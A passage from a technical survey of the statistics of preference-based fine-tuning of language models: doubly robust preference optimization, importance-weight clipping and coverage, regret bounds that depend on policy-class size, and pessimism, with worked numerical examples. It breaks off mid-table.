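Real preference labels compare two responses, so there is no individual rating to average. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, get around this by changing the target. Their method, Doubly Robust Preference Optimization (DRPO), estimates the probability that a labeller prefers the policy's response to the reference model's:

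p(π) = E[ g(x, a, b) ], with a drawn from π and b from π_ref

Here g(x, a, b) is the true probability that a labeller prefers a to b. The reference model scores 0.5. The definition does not need a reward or the Bradley-Terry model, so it makes sense even if preferences form cycles. It also suits the data, because both labelled responses come from the reference model and only one of them has to represent a response from the policy.

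However, a win rate ignores how much better the winning response is. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds and all of the reference model's responses have reward 0. A policy whose responses all have reward 1 wins 73.1% of comparisons. A policy whose responses have reward 3 half the time and 0 otherwise has a higher average reward, 1.5, but wins only 72.6%. Xu and colleagues show that the two targets lead to the same policy if the policy class contains one that always gives the best response. In that case a small shortfall in win rate also implies a small regret in reward, but the regret can be much larger than the shortfall. If rewards span a range of 3, a shortfall of 0.01 in win rate allows a regret of up to 0.22.

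### The estimating function

Take a labelled pair a₁ and a₂, and let Z be 1 if the labeller preferred a₁ and 0 otherwise. Let ĝ be a fitted preference model, which may be a Bradley-Terry reward model or something more general. Let ŵ be the ratio of the policy's probability to the estimated reference probability. Each pair contributes one of the following to the estimate of p(π):

Plug-in: E_π[ ĝ(x, a, a₁) + ĝ(x, a, a₂) ] / 2

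Weighting: [ ŵ(x, a₁) · Z + ŵ(x, a₂) · (1 − Z) ] / 2

Doubly robust: plug-in + [ ŵ(x, a₁) − ŵ(x, a₂) ] · [ Z − ĝ(x, a₁, a₂) ] / 2

To compute the plug-in part, the algorithm samples new responses from the policy and uses the preference model to compare them with the two labelled ones. The correction is the preference model's error on the labelled pair, weighted by how much a₁'s ratio exceeds a₂'s. If the two ratios are equal, the correction is zero, whichever response the labeller preferred.

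Suppose the policy is three times as likely as the reference model to produce a₁ and half as likely to produce a₂, and the preference model gives a₁ a 70% chance of winning. The difference in weights is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The correction is 2.5 × 0.3/2 = 0.375 when a₁ wins and −2.5 × 0.7/2 = −0.875 when it loses. The average correction is zero if a₁ really wins 70% of the time, and −0.25 if it wins only half the time.

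If the preference model treats the two orders of a pair consistently, the bias of the doubly robust estimate is

E[ ( ŵ(x, a₁) − w(x, a₁) ) · ( g(x, a₁, a₂) − ĝ(x, a₁, a₂) ) ]

Every term in the bias is an error in the weights times an error in the preference model. If a developer knows its sampling probabilities, ŵ = w and the bias is zero, however bad the preference model is. Xu and colleagues also prove that the estimator's mean squared error approaches the smallest that any well-behaved estimator can achieve, given cross-fitting and the usual product condition.

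### Regret bounds for three kinds of method

DRPO chooses the policy that maximizes the doubly robust estimate minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Its regret proof begins with the same inequality as the econometric proofs, plus a term for the penalty. Xu and colleagues derive comparable bounds for methods like PPO and DPO, assuming the Bradley-Terry model holds. In the table, e_r is the root-mean-squared error of the reward model, e_ref is the root-mean-squared relative error in the reference probabilities, v measures the complexity of the policy class, and c is the smallest gap in reward between the best response to a prompt and the second-best. The table omits constants and a smaller term, v/n.

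| Method | Regret is at most of order |
|---|---|
| DRPO | β + √(v/n) + e_ref · e_r |
| PPO-type | β + √(v/n) + e_r |
| DPO-type | e^(−c/β) + (1/β) · √(v/n) + e_ref |

With a reward error of 0.2 and a reference error of 0.1, the last terms are 0.02 for DRPO, 0.2 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO. DPO calculates the reward from the probability ratio, so a wrong reference probability in the denominator gives a wrong reward. Xu and colleagues argue that these first-order losses are not artefacts of the proof. For example, a fixed error in DPO's reference probabilities can leave a regret that no amount of data removes.

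If the developer knows the reference probabilities exactly, the last term vanishes for both DRPO and DPO. DRPO still has a theoretical advantage over DPO because it doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model and its sampling error isn't divided by β. DPO's bound also requires every response to have at least some fixed probability, which is unrealistic for text. DRPO's advantage over PPO is larger, since knowing the reference probabilities doesn't reduce the error in PPO's reward model.

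When the Bradley-Terry model does not hold, Xu and colleagues bound the shortfall in win rate instead. The bound has the same form as DRPO's in the table, with the preference model's error in place of the reward model's. In their review of the statistics of RLHF, Liu and colleagues say this product of errors distinguishes DRPO from methods whose errors accumulate at first order.

### Bounded ratios in the theorem, clipped ratios in the code

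These results all assume the strongest of the coverage conditions, a limit B on the probability ratio for every policy in the class, and the orders in the table don't show how strongly the bounds depend on B. In the appendix, Xu and colleagues give DRPO's sampling term as B · √(v log B / n), while PPO's reward error is multiplied by √B. For a very simple class (v = 10), 100,000 labelled pairs and B = 100, DRPO's term is about 2.1, ignoring constants, so the bound is vacuous in this case because two win rates cannot differ by more than 1. The bound is probably looser than necessary, since the variance they calculate for a single policy grows like B, while the bound for the whole class allows for B².

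The implementation clips the ratios to a stated range of 0.04 to 2.5 to keep a few pairs from dominating the training. The upper limit matters for ordinary text. In the summarization experiments, responses could be up to 128 tokens long, and the ratio for a response of that length passes 2.5 once training has made its average token about 0.7% more likely.

Clipping the weights brings back the bias that the correction was meant to remove. In the example with a reference probability of 0.05, capping the weight at 2.5 instead of 20 leaves one eighth of the correction. The estimate becomes 0.775 with a standard error of about 0.003, so it is precise but wrong, even though the developer knows the reference probabilities exactly. The clipped method is a compromise between plug-in and doubly robust estimation, and the double robustness theorem doesn't apply to it.

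Rawat describes a less arbitrary compromise for sequential decisions, an estimator known as MAGIC. It blends a model's estimate with weighted ones and chooses the mixture with the lowest estimated mean squared error. But a team has to estimate that error from the same data. If no labelled response resembles the policy's, the correction will show no variance in the data, so the team will see no reason to distrust it.

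### Testing double robustness on film reviews

Xu and colleagues first tested the estimator on a task where they knew the true reward. Their reference model was GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model, fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews. It completed reviews from their first five words, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the true reward and the Bradley-Terry preference labels. They then trained a policy with DPO to write positive reviews. Direct simulation showed that, under the classifier's reward, this policy's reviews were preferred to the reference model's with probability 0.681.

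The test was to recover 0.681 from labelled pairs written by the reference model. It compared four versions of the doubly robust estimator, pairing a right or wrong preference model with a right or wrong reference model. The wrong preference model returned a random number between 0 and 1, and the wrong reference model was GPT-Neo before fine-tuning. Over 500 simulations, the error was by far the largest when both models were wrong, and it barely fell beyond 800 pairs. Getting either model right reduced the error substantially, and with both right it was close to zero at 1,500 pairs.

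They repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the square roots of their reported mean squared errors, so the figures are on the same scale as the win probability.

| Models used by the estimator | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.020 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 |
| Wrong reference model | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.092 |
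| Both wrong | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.214 |

The row for the wrong preference model matters most to a developer who knows the sampling probabilities but distrusts the reward model. If the correction removed all the bias, tripling the data from 1,000 to 3,000 pairs should have cut the error from 0.137 to about 0.08. It fell only to 0.129, which points to a remaining bias of more than 0.1. The likely cause is clipping, since Xu and colleagues capped the weights at 100 in this test and nothing else in that version was wrong apart from the preference model. The experiment supports double robustness in that one good model is much better than none, but with the larger model, the vanishing error guaranteed by the theorem appears only when the preference model is also right.

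### Training with DRPO

They then trained policies on two tasks. The first was TL;DR, which asks for short summaries of Reddit posts, and the models had a billion parameters. The available reference model had been fine-tuned on a filtered part of the data, so its probabilities were somewhat wrong. The second task was dialogue from HH-RLHF, with models of 1.5 billion parameters. DRPO used either the same Bradley-Terry reward model as PPO or a general preference model that allows cyclic preferences.

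On TL;DR, both versions clearly beat PPO and DPO, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. On HH-RLHF, the version with the general preference model did best. The Bradley-Terry version beat PPO in 57% of comparisons but only matched DPO.

The table adds seven variants of DPO. The middle column shows how often the Bradley-Terry version of DRPO beat each one on TL;DR. The right-hand column shows how often each model trained on HH-RLHF beat the model it started from on AlpacaEval 2.0, after an adjustment for length. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a set of general instructions unlike the training data. DRPO used the general preference model for this column, and the figures come from the slides *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs* by Xu, Ye and colleagues.

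| Method | DRPO's win rate against it, TL;DR | Its win rate against the starting model, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% | 92.2% |
| rDPO | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| DRPO | – | 86.4% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 85.1% |
| DPO | – | 83.9% |
| RSO | 69.5% | 80.6% |
| IPO | 98.5% | 78.3% |
| ORPO | 57.5% | 75.9% |
| CPO | 90.0% | 73.6% |

On AlpacaEval, DRPO performs about as well as rDPO and cDPO but much worse than Dr. DPO. These three variants of DPO allow for mislabelled pairs, which HH-RLHF probably contains. Xu and colleagues expect DRPO to improve with a preference model that also allows for mislabelling. This is plausible because the theory allows any preference model, but they did not test it.

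The TL;DR results are more favourable, but it is hard to know how much of the gain comes from the correction. DRPO samples new responses during training, as PPO does, while DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. The closest comparison is therefore with PPO using the same reward model, but PPO also has a different target and optimizer. DRPO's target is a win probability, which cannot exceed 1, so DRPO gains little from a response with an extremely high score, whereas PPO can gain a lot. This difference alone might reduce overoptimization. The DPO variants mostly ran with default settings, which may help explain DRPO's 98.5% win rate over IPO, a method with the same target. The TL;DR percentages in the table are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 comparisons each. If so, the 57.5% win rate against ORPO is barely distinguishable from a tie.

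Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can have high variance when the policy is far from the reference model and that clipping only partly solves this. They did not train larger models.

### When the policies are further apart

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) got less encouraging results in *Causal Judge Evaluation* when they tested how well 13 estimators ranked five language model configurations on 4,961 Arena prompts. The logged responses came from Llama 3.3 70B. The other four configurations were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a model told to be unhelpful. They treated GPT-5's quality scores as the truth and used a much cheaper model to score every response.

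The best plug-in method put 94.4% of pairs of configurations in the right order, compared with 94.1% for the best comparable doubly robust method, although the researchers had expected doubly robust estimation to win. The plug-in method calibrated the cheap scores against a sample of GPT-5's scores, then scored new responses from each configuration. Weighting the logged responses ordered 47% of pairs correctly, no better than chance, even after a procedure to stabilize the weights.

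Their explanation is coverage. Take any set of responses that the policy gives with probability q and the reference model with probability p, and let σ be the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any response in the set. Landesberg and Narayan prove that a weighted estimate then has a standard error of at least

σ · q / √(p · n)

In the example with 10,000 ratings, q is 1 and σ is 0.49. The limit is 0.022 when p is 0.05, and 1.55 when p is one in 100,000. In the Arena data, between 19% and 49% of the logged responses were typical of each of the three configurations that really differed from the logging model. The doubly robust estimator relied on its outcome model, and the weights added mostly noise.

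Stabilizing the weights raised the effective sample size from below 1% of the data to more than 80% without improving the ranking. Like clipping, stabilization can hide missing coverage, because nearly equal weights always give a high effective sample size but estimate the reference model's average, whichever policy the team wants to evaluate.

Landesberg and Narayan also found that the sampling probabilities can be unreliable. The configuration that differed only in its random seed should have had a weight of 1 on every response and an effective sample size of 100%, but its effective sample size was 26%. They suggest that this may be due to differences in tokenization or randomness in the service that computed the probabilities. Even a small error matters, because a computed probability 1% too high on every token makes the probability of a 200-token response 7 times too high. A developer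 can run the same test by computing its reference model's response probabilities twice and taking the ratio. If the ratio is not close to 1, the developer should expect the correction to be unreliable.

The study compares separate models and prompts, so its results may be too pessimistic for a policy that differs only slightly from its reference model. It also evaluates policies without training any. But its results are consistent with the arithmetic of the simple example. When a developer knows its sampling probabilities, correcting bias requires no new labels and little extra computation, and the obstacle is the variance caused by poor coverage.

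### Using the probabilities to fit the reward model

A team can also apply the weights earlier, when fitting the reward model. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly can only approximate them, and the best approximation depends on the distribution of responses. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) periodically refit the reward model during training, weighting each labelled pair by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than the policy that generated it. This favours accuracy on the responses the current policy is likely to produce. The method needs no new labels, and in their experiments on summarization and chatbot data it led to better policies than PPO or DPO.

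The weight for a pair is the product of the ratios for its two responses, so it grows faster than the weights in DRPO. If both responses have become 20 times as likely, the pair gets a weight of 400. Ackermann and colleagues bound the excess loss of the reward model by a quantity proportional to the largest weight, and in practice they can flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. If the policy always gives one response, the only pairs with positive weight compare that response with itself, so their labels contain no information. DRPO avoids this problem because it compares the policy's responses with the reference model's.

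Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use the reference model without any ratios. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), trains a larger auxiliary preference model alongside the simple reward model that the policy will optimize. It then changes the loss used to fit the reward model in three steps:

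1. Compute the usual loss on the labelled pairs.
2. Subtract the loss that the auxiliary model would predict for those same pairs.
3. Add the loss that the auxiliary model predicts for many new pairs sampled from the reference model, which need no human labels.

If the new pairs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, the changes in steps 2 and 3 cancel on average, so they introduce no bias. If the auxiliary model is good, they remove much of the noise from labelling only a limited set of pairs. Ye and colleagues prove that the changes reduce the variance of the fitted reward and tighten the regret bound when the reward or preference model is misspecified. They make no difference in large samples when the model is correct. On HH-RLHF, a judge preferred VRPO's responses to those of nine other methods in 53% to 98% of comparisons.

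VRPO stays stable because its weights do not involve the new policy. For the same reason, it does not correct the reward model's errors on responses that the policy favours but the reference model rarely gives. It brings the reward model closer to the best fit on the reference model's responses. The remaining error on those responses can grow by a factor of √C(π) under the policy.

Frauen and colleagues cite newer work that extends doubly robust preference learning to use labellers' response times. They also cite methods that relax the Bradley-Terry model, such as Kallus's method for an unknown link function. These extensions get more information from each comparison or assume less about it, but if nobody compared a response, there is still no label to correct its score.

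## Limiting the set of policies searched

Even if the data cover every policy well, regret bounds contain a term for the size of the set of policies searched. Econometricians keep this term small by searching only simple rules. For a language model with a billion weights, the term is so large that the bound is useless.

### Why treatment rules are simple

Many of the reasons for limiting the set of policies are practical. Athey and Wager mention emergency medics and police officers who must apply a rule in the field, websites that need an answer quickly, and fairness requirements that limit which characteristics a rule may use. Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018), in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, add that institutions want rules they can audit.

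Simple rules also have a lower VC dimension, which makes the √(VC/n) term in the regret bound smaller. The table uses the formulas collected in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, where p is the number of covariates. Except for linear scores, the formulas give only the order of magnitude.

| Class of rules | VC dimension | Example | √(VC/n) for 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score compared with a threshold | p + 1 | 28 covariates | 0.05 |
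| Decision tree with L levels of questions | 2^L · log p | 2 levels, 28 covariates | 0.04 |
| Decision tree with L levels of questions | 2^L · log p | 5 levels, 28 covariates | 0.10 |
| Neural network with L layers and w weights | L · w · log w | 3 layers, 1,000 weights | 1.4 |

Each extra level roughly doubles the VC dimension of a class of decision trees. Athey and Wager's theorem requires the VC dimension to grow more slowly than √n, so the trees can gain at most about one level each time the sample size n quadruples. A budget limit cannot raise the VC dimension, because it only removes rules from the class. For example, if officials can afford to treat only 30% of applicants, they exclude every rule that would treat more.

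### More than two treatments

VC dimension applies only to a choice between two treatments. For more, Zhou and colleagues use a covering number N(ε). This is the smallest number of rules from the class such that every other rule in it disagrees with one of them about at most a share ε of people, whichever people the data contain. They combine the covering numbers at all scales into an entropy integral:

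J(Π) = ∫ √( log N(ε², Π) ) dε, with ε running from 0 to 1

With two treatments, J is at most 2.5 · √VC. Under much the same assumptions as for two treatments, including a minimum probability for every treatment, Zhou and colleagues prove that in large samples, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

regret ≤ ( 54.4√2 · J(Π) + 435.2 + √(2 log(1/δ)) ) · √(V*/n)

V* measures how noisy the doubly robust scores are when comparing two policies, for the worst pair in the class.

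For trees, the covering number comes from counting. A tree with L levels has 2^L − 1 questions and 2^L endpoints. To approximate it, one chooses a covariate and one of about L/ε thresholds for each question, and one of d treatments for each endpoint. This gives

J ≤ √( (2^L − 1) log p + 2^L log d ) + (4/3) · L^(1/4) · √(2^L − 1)

The limit on J grows with the number of treatments, d, only as √(log d). Zhou and colleagues contrast this with an earlier bound by Kallus, which for trees grows like d². For a two-level tree with 28 covariates, the limit on J is 6.3 with two treatments and 8.9 with 1,000. With 10^470 treatments, the number of possible 100-token texts, it is only 69.

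Such a tree gives each person one of four fixed texts, so it is far simpler than a language model, which can write a different text for every prompt. Increasing the number of treatments raises the bound more through V*. With 1,000 equally likely treatments, each has a propensity score of 0.001, and V* is about 500 times larger than with two. This multiplies the bound by about 22.

The constants are also large. With two equally likely treatments, small effects and a noise variance of 0.25, V* is about 1. The bound for the two-level tree then falls below 1 only when the sample reaches about 850,000 people. Zhou and colleagues say the constants can be tightened.

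### The same formula with a billion weights

Suppose a language model has a billion weights and a team has a million comparisons. Counting one unit of VC dimension per weight, which is less than the formula for neural networks gives, yields

√(VC/n) = √(10⁹/10⁶) ≈ 32

This bound is vacuous for a regret between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 100 billion comparisons. With the neural network formula and 30 layers, the bound is almost 800.

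RLHF theory often counts policies instead. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. For n = 1 million, the usual term √(log|Π|/n) is about 105. A regret proof in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) also multiplies this kind of term by e^(2R), where R limits the size of the reward. For R = 3, e^(2R) is about 400.

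Improving coverage cannot fix this. The coverage coefficient multiplies the class-size term and is never below 1, so perfect coverage still leaves 105.

Even a regret limit that doesn't grow with the number of rounds can depend on the size of the class. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that if new labels arrive in every round, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. The limit contains log(2N)/c, where N measures the size of the class and c is a constant that depends on the problem. If log(2N) is 11 billion and c is 1, regret could be at its maximum in each of the first 11 billion rounds without exceeding the limit.

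These figures are upper bounds, so a trained model could still have low regret, but a useful guarantee has to rely on something other than the number of weights.

### Counting reward models instead of policies

Standard RLHF uses the labels only to fit the reward model, and this suggests bounding the complexity of that model instead. Let V̂(π) be a policy's average score over all prompts and V̂ₘ(π) its average score on the m prompts used in training. Then

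V̂ₘ(π) − V(π) = [ V̂ₘ(π) − V̂(π) ] + [ V̂(π) − V(π) ]

The right bracket is the reward model's error under the policy. The transfer inequality bounds this error for every policy at once, so the bound depends on the policies' coverage and how well the labels determine the reward, not on the number of policies.

The left bracket arises because a policy can do better on the training prompts than on new ones. It depends on the policy class, but prompts are much cheaper than labels, so a team can avoid most of the problem by not reusing them. For example, if each of Rufus-Air's 29 iterations used one batch of 768 prompts, training needed only about 22,000 of the 75,815 available. When every prompt is new, the average score on a batch before the update is an unbiased estimate of V̂ for the current policy.

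Whether this helps depends on the reward model. For the one used with Rufus-Air, counting one unit of complexity per parameter, √(8 × 10⁹ / 2.6 × 10⁷) is about 18, which is still too large to be useful.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proposes that reward functions are often simpler than the policies that maximize them, just as checking a solution to a puzzle can be easier than finding one. If so, a learner that favours simple functions would need fewer samples to learn the reward. In the paper's experiments, an ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences better than one defined through a policy's probabilities, as in DPO. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't provide a bound. A bound based on the number of functions an 8-billion-parameter network can represent is the same whether or not the true reward is simple.

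*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) bounds regret using two other measures of complexity: the number of functions needed to approximate a class, and the class's Bellman eluder dimension, which is roughly how many different situations a learner must see before it can predict the rest. A team would need to show that both are small for its own reward model.

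### A linear reward on fixed features

A more restrictive option is to freeze a pretrained network and fit only a weighted sum of its internal features. With 4,096 features and a million comparisons,

√(d/n) = √(4,096 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.06

This is the only calculation so far that gives a small number for preference labels. The number leaves out constants, and poor coverage multiplies it. If the feature coverage constant is 100, it becomes 0.64.

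The calculation also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, and that the features do not depend on the labels used to fit the weights. Teams usually train the whole reward model on the same labels, which violates the second assumption. They could satisfy it by splitting the data, as in cross-fitting. Training the features on half the labels and fitting the weights on the other half raises the figure only to 0.09.

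Linearity is harder to ensure, and a class that is too small causes errors that more labels cannot remove. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives a three-response example in which DPO's policy class is so restricted that DPO can learn only a constant reward, so it returns the reference model whatever the true reward is. RLHF with a larger class of reward models finds a better policy. A team can check for this problem by comparing the linear model with a fully trained one on held-out labels, although similar accuracy there does not guarantee similar accuracy on the optimized policy's responses.

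Recent theoretical work uses the linear assumption without testing it on language models. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, with no direct dependence on the number of features. They assume that training observes the true reward, so the result concerns only the left bracket. They also assume that the feature vectors of all possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent, which allows at most 4,096 responses per prompt with 4,096 features. Their experiments are small simulations, and the main tests use 24 and 32 dimensions.

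### Policies with a short description

Training might reach only a small part of the class that the weights could represent. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this idea into a usable bound by charging each policy for the length of its description. If a policy differs from a fixed base model by an update that takes b bits to write down, then with probability at least 1 − δ

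true average reward ≥ measured average − (1 + 1/√k) · √( (b log 2 + 2 log b + log(2/δ)) / (2m) )

for rewards between 0 and 1, with m training prompts and k responses per prompt. The team must fix the code for describing updates before seeing the data. The bound then holds for all policies at once, so it doesn't matter how the team found the policy. It can use a large model to search and pay only for the description of the final one.

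The experiments started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. For each of four kinds of task, the researchers trained a teacher with reinforcement learning, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices added to the model's weights. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each number to one of five values. The resulting updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits.

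For programming, with 3,426 bits and 504,885 tasks, the penalty in the formula is about 0.055. Counting all 4 billion weights at 16 bits each would raise it to more than 200. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. The bound for the 4-billion-parameter model was useless when the student used standard LoRA instead, even in its smallest form.

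This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce large improvements within a very small class of policies, but the rewards came from checking answers and running tests, not from a reward model that could be wrong. With a learned reward, the same calculation would guarantee only a high average score from the reward model on new prompts. If a team instead compressed the reward model to 8,000 bits and trained it on a million labels, the corresponding term would be about 0.05, but the experiment does not show whether such a small update can capture human preferences. Zhu and colleagues also did not test larger models, and their main bound requires deployed prompts to resemble the training prompts.

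The description length matters only because the team tests the policy on the same prompts it used to choose it. Zhu and colleagues prove that the bound does not depend on description length if the team chooses the policy without using the test prompts. With 4,096 such test prompts and 64 responses to each, the penalty is about 0.02, regardless of how many weights the model has.

### Stopping before the maximum

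The econometric proofs assume that the analyst uses the rule with the highest estimated value. An analyst can find that rule among shallow decision trees. Zhou and colleagues report that a general-purpose solver took around three hours on a laptop to find the best two-level tree for 500 people with 10 covariates, while their own search algorithm can process millions of people within hours. Athey and Wager caution in their 2018 draft that their results do not cover faster, approximate methods.

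A regret guarantee against the best policy in the class depends on how far the optimizer fell short of the highest-scoring policy. An RLHF team cannot know this shortfall, because nobody can find the highest-scoring policy that a billion weights can represent. If the guarantee instead compares the trained policy with the reference model or the previous release, the shortfall is that model's average score minus the trained policy's. The team can measure both averages, and the difference is usually negative because training raises the score.

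Stopping early can also improve the guarantee, because a policy that has moved less from the reference model has a smaller coverage coefficient. We can calculate the trade-off with the bound by Laidlaw and colleagues. Suppose that, on the reference model's responses, the reward model's scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8 with true reward. If training shifts that distribution up by t standard deviations without changing its shape, the coverage coefficient is e^(t²).

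| Gain in score | Coverage coefficient | Guaranteed gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| 1.3 | 5.4 | 0.05 |
| 2.0 | 54.6 | −2.99 |

Gains are in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. The guarantee is best when the score rises by about 0.8 and disappears soon after 1.3. True reward may keep rising beyond that point, but the correlation alone no longer guarantees any improvement.

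Unlike the previous result, the bound by Li and colleagues always improves with more training. Stopping early helps when the reward model has errors to exploit, but Li and colleagues let the optimizer see the true reward, so there are none. After T steps of gradient ascent on all n prompts, their bound is of order T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2). With one randomly chosen prompt per step, the first term is T^(−1/8), and matching the accuracy of full optimization takes about n⁴ steps, or 10^16 for 10,000 prompts.

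A team cannot tell from the reward model's score when to stop optimizing, but it can save checkpoints and have people rate new responses from each, which limits the search to a very small class of policies. With 30 checkpoints and 1,000 ratings of each on a scale from 0 to 1, all 30 averages are within 0.06 of their true values with 95% confidence. The checkpoint with the highest average therefore has a regret, measured by the ratings, of at most 0.12 relative to the best of the 30.

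## Ranking policies by a lower bound on their value

A team that cannot collect more labels can choose the policy with the highest lower bound on its value, rather than the one with the highest estimated value. Theorists call this pessimism. It gives a regret guarantee without requiring data on every policy the optimizer might reach.

### Why the error at the learned policy drops out

Suppose people rate responses as good (1) or bad (0). One response averages 0.60 over 1,000 labels, and another averages 0.75 over 4. Maximizing the estimate picks the response with 4 labels. The standard errors are 0.015 and 0.217, so subtracting two standard errors gives lower bounds of 0.57 and 0.32, and ranking by the lower bound picks the response with 1,000 labels.

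Pessimism matters more when the search includes more responses. A response with a true average of 0.5 has a 31% chance of getting at least three good ratings out of four, which gives it an observed average of at least 0.75. If the search includes 20 such responses, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them appears to beat 0.60.

To turn this into a guarantee, let U(π) be a margin of error that holds for every policy in the class at once, so that |V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ U(π). Define the lower bound L(π) = V̂(π) − U(π), and let π̂ now be the policy with the highest L. The earlier decomposition works with L in place of V̂:

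V(π*) − V(π̂) = [ V(π*) − L(π*) ] + [ L(π*) − L(π̂) ] + [ L(π̂) − V(π̂) ]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no policy has a higher L than π̂. The right bracket, which could be large when the analyst maximized V̂, cannot be positive either, because L(π̂) is a lower bound on V(π̂). The left bracket is at most 2U(π*), so

R(π̂) ≤ 2 · U(π*)

Regret depends only on the uncertainty about the best policy, and the analyst doesn't need to know which policy that is. The same steps work for any comparator π′ in the class, with U(π′) on the right-hand side.

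The margins have to be valid, and two standard errors are not always enough. If all four ratings of a response are good, the estimated standard error is zero and the supposed lower bound is 1. If 20 responses each have a true average of 0.5 and get four ratings, there is a 72% chance that at least one gets all good ratings. An exact 95% confidence interval for four good ratings out of four starts at 0.40, which would leave the well-tested response in first place.

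### Treatment rules without overlap

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, build an algorithm for treatment rules on this argument. They assume unconfoundedness, outcomes between 0 and 1, and known propensity scores, which need not stay away from zero. The estimate V̂ is the usual doubly robust one. The margin is U(π) = c · S(π), where c is a constant and S(π) is the largest of three measures of how much the estimate can vary. The main one is

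(1/n) · √( Σ 1 / e(Xᵢ, π(Xᵢ)) )

where e(x, d) is the propensity score for treatment d. Another measure counts only the people whose actual treatment agreed with the rule, and the third guards against a few extreme weights. For a rule that picks one treatment per person, the average of 1/e is the coverage coefficient, so the main measure is about √(C(π)/n). (This is also why a chi-squared penalty can act as pessimism.)

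The margin depends on the propensity scores, not the outcomes, so it does not shrink when the data contain no relevant cases. With 10,000 rated responses and a policy that always gives the same response, S is 0.045 if the reference model gives that response with probability 0.05. If the probability is one in 100,000, the main measure alone is 3.2, which is more than the whole range of the ratings, even if the response never appears in the data.

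The hard part of the proof is showing that one constant c works for every policy. Inequalities based on the largest possible term fail because, without overlap, a weight can be arbitrarily large. Bernstein's inequality depends mainly on the variance of the terms, and its empirical version estimates that variance from the data, but the standard versions still need bounded terms. Jin and colleagues avoid this requirement by bounding the ratio of the error to S(π) instead of the error itself. A huge weight raises both, so the ratio stays moderate. They prove that c of order √(N log n) is enough, where N is the Natarajan dimension, an extension of VC dimension to more than two treatments.

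The resulting regret bound, 2c · S(π*), requires no overlap assumption. If the treatments chosen by the best rule have probability at least κ* for everyone, regret is of order √(N/(κ*n)), up to logarithmic factors, however rare the other treatments are. No method can guarantee an expected regret below 0.12 · √(N/(κ*n)) in the worst case, so overlap for the best rule limits how well any method can learn.

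The theorem's constants are so large that the form of the bound is more useful than its numerical value. With N = 10, two equally likely treatments and 95% confidence, c is about 150 for 10,000 people, and the bound falls below 1 only at about 230,000 people. In their experiments on real datasets, Jin and colleagues choose c by cross-validation from values between 0.1 and 15, but the theorem does not cover penalties this small.

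The experiments still show the expected benefit of pessimism when some treatments are rarely given. In a simulation with five treatments, the data-collecting process gave the best treatment 90% of the time and the second-best 1% of the time. Maximizing the estimate often picked the wrong treatment, and pessimism largely fixed this. When the process gave the best treatment only 10% of the time and the second-best 80%, both methods tended to miss the best one, but pessimism chose the well-tested second-best. When all five treatments were equally likely, the two methods performed about the same. On 33 real classification datasets converted into treatment problems, pessimism did better on many when the probabilities of some treatments shrank quickly, and about equally well when they shrank slowly.

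Jin and colleagues leave estimated propensities as an open problem, because the usual analysis of errors in the weights itself relies on overlap. The theorem therefore does not apply when an RLHF team reuses a public preference dataset and has to estimate the propensities. Even when the propensities are known, the constant c depends on the complexity of the policy class, so the theorem gives no useful bound for the class of all policies a language model can represent.

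### Pessimism with a linear reward

The 2023 RLHF analysis by Zhu and colleagues avoids that problem by placing the uncertainty in the reward. Its counterexample to maximizing the fitted reward has one prompt with four possible responses. The reward is a weighted sum of two features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. (The construction also has a third feature, which none of the responses has.)

| Response | Features it has | True reward | Comparisons in the data |
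|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both | −0.9 | n − 1 with B |
| B | The harmful one | −1 | n − 1 with A, one with C |
| C | Neither | 0 | One with B |
| D | The helpful one | 0.1 | None |

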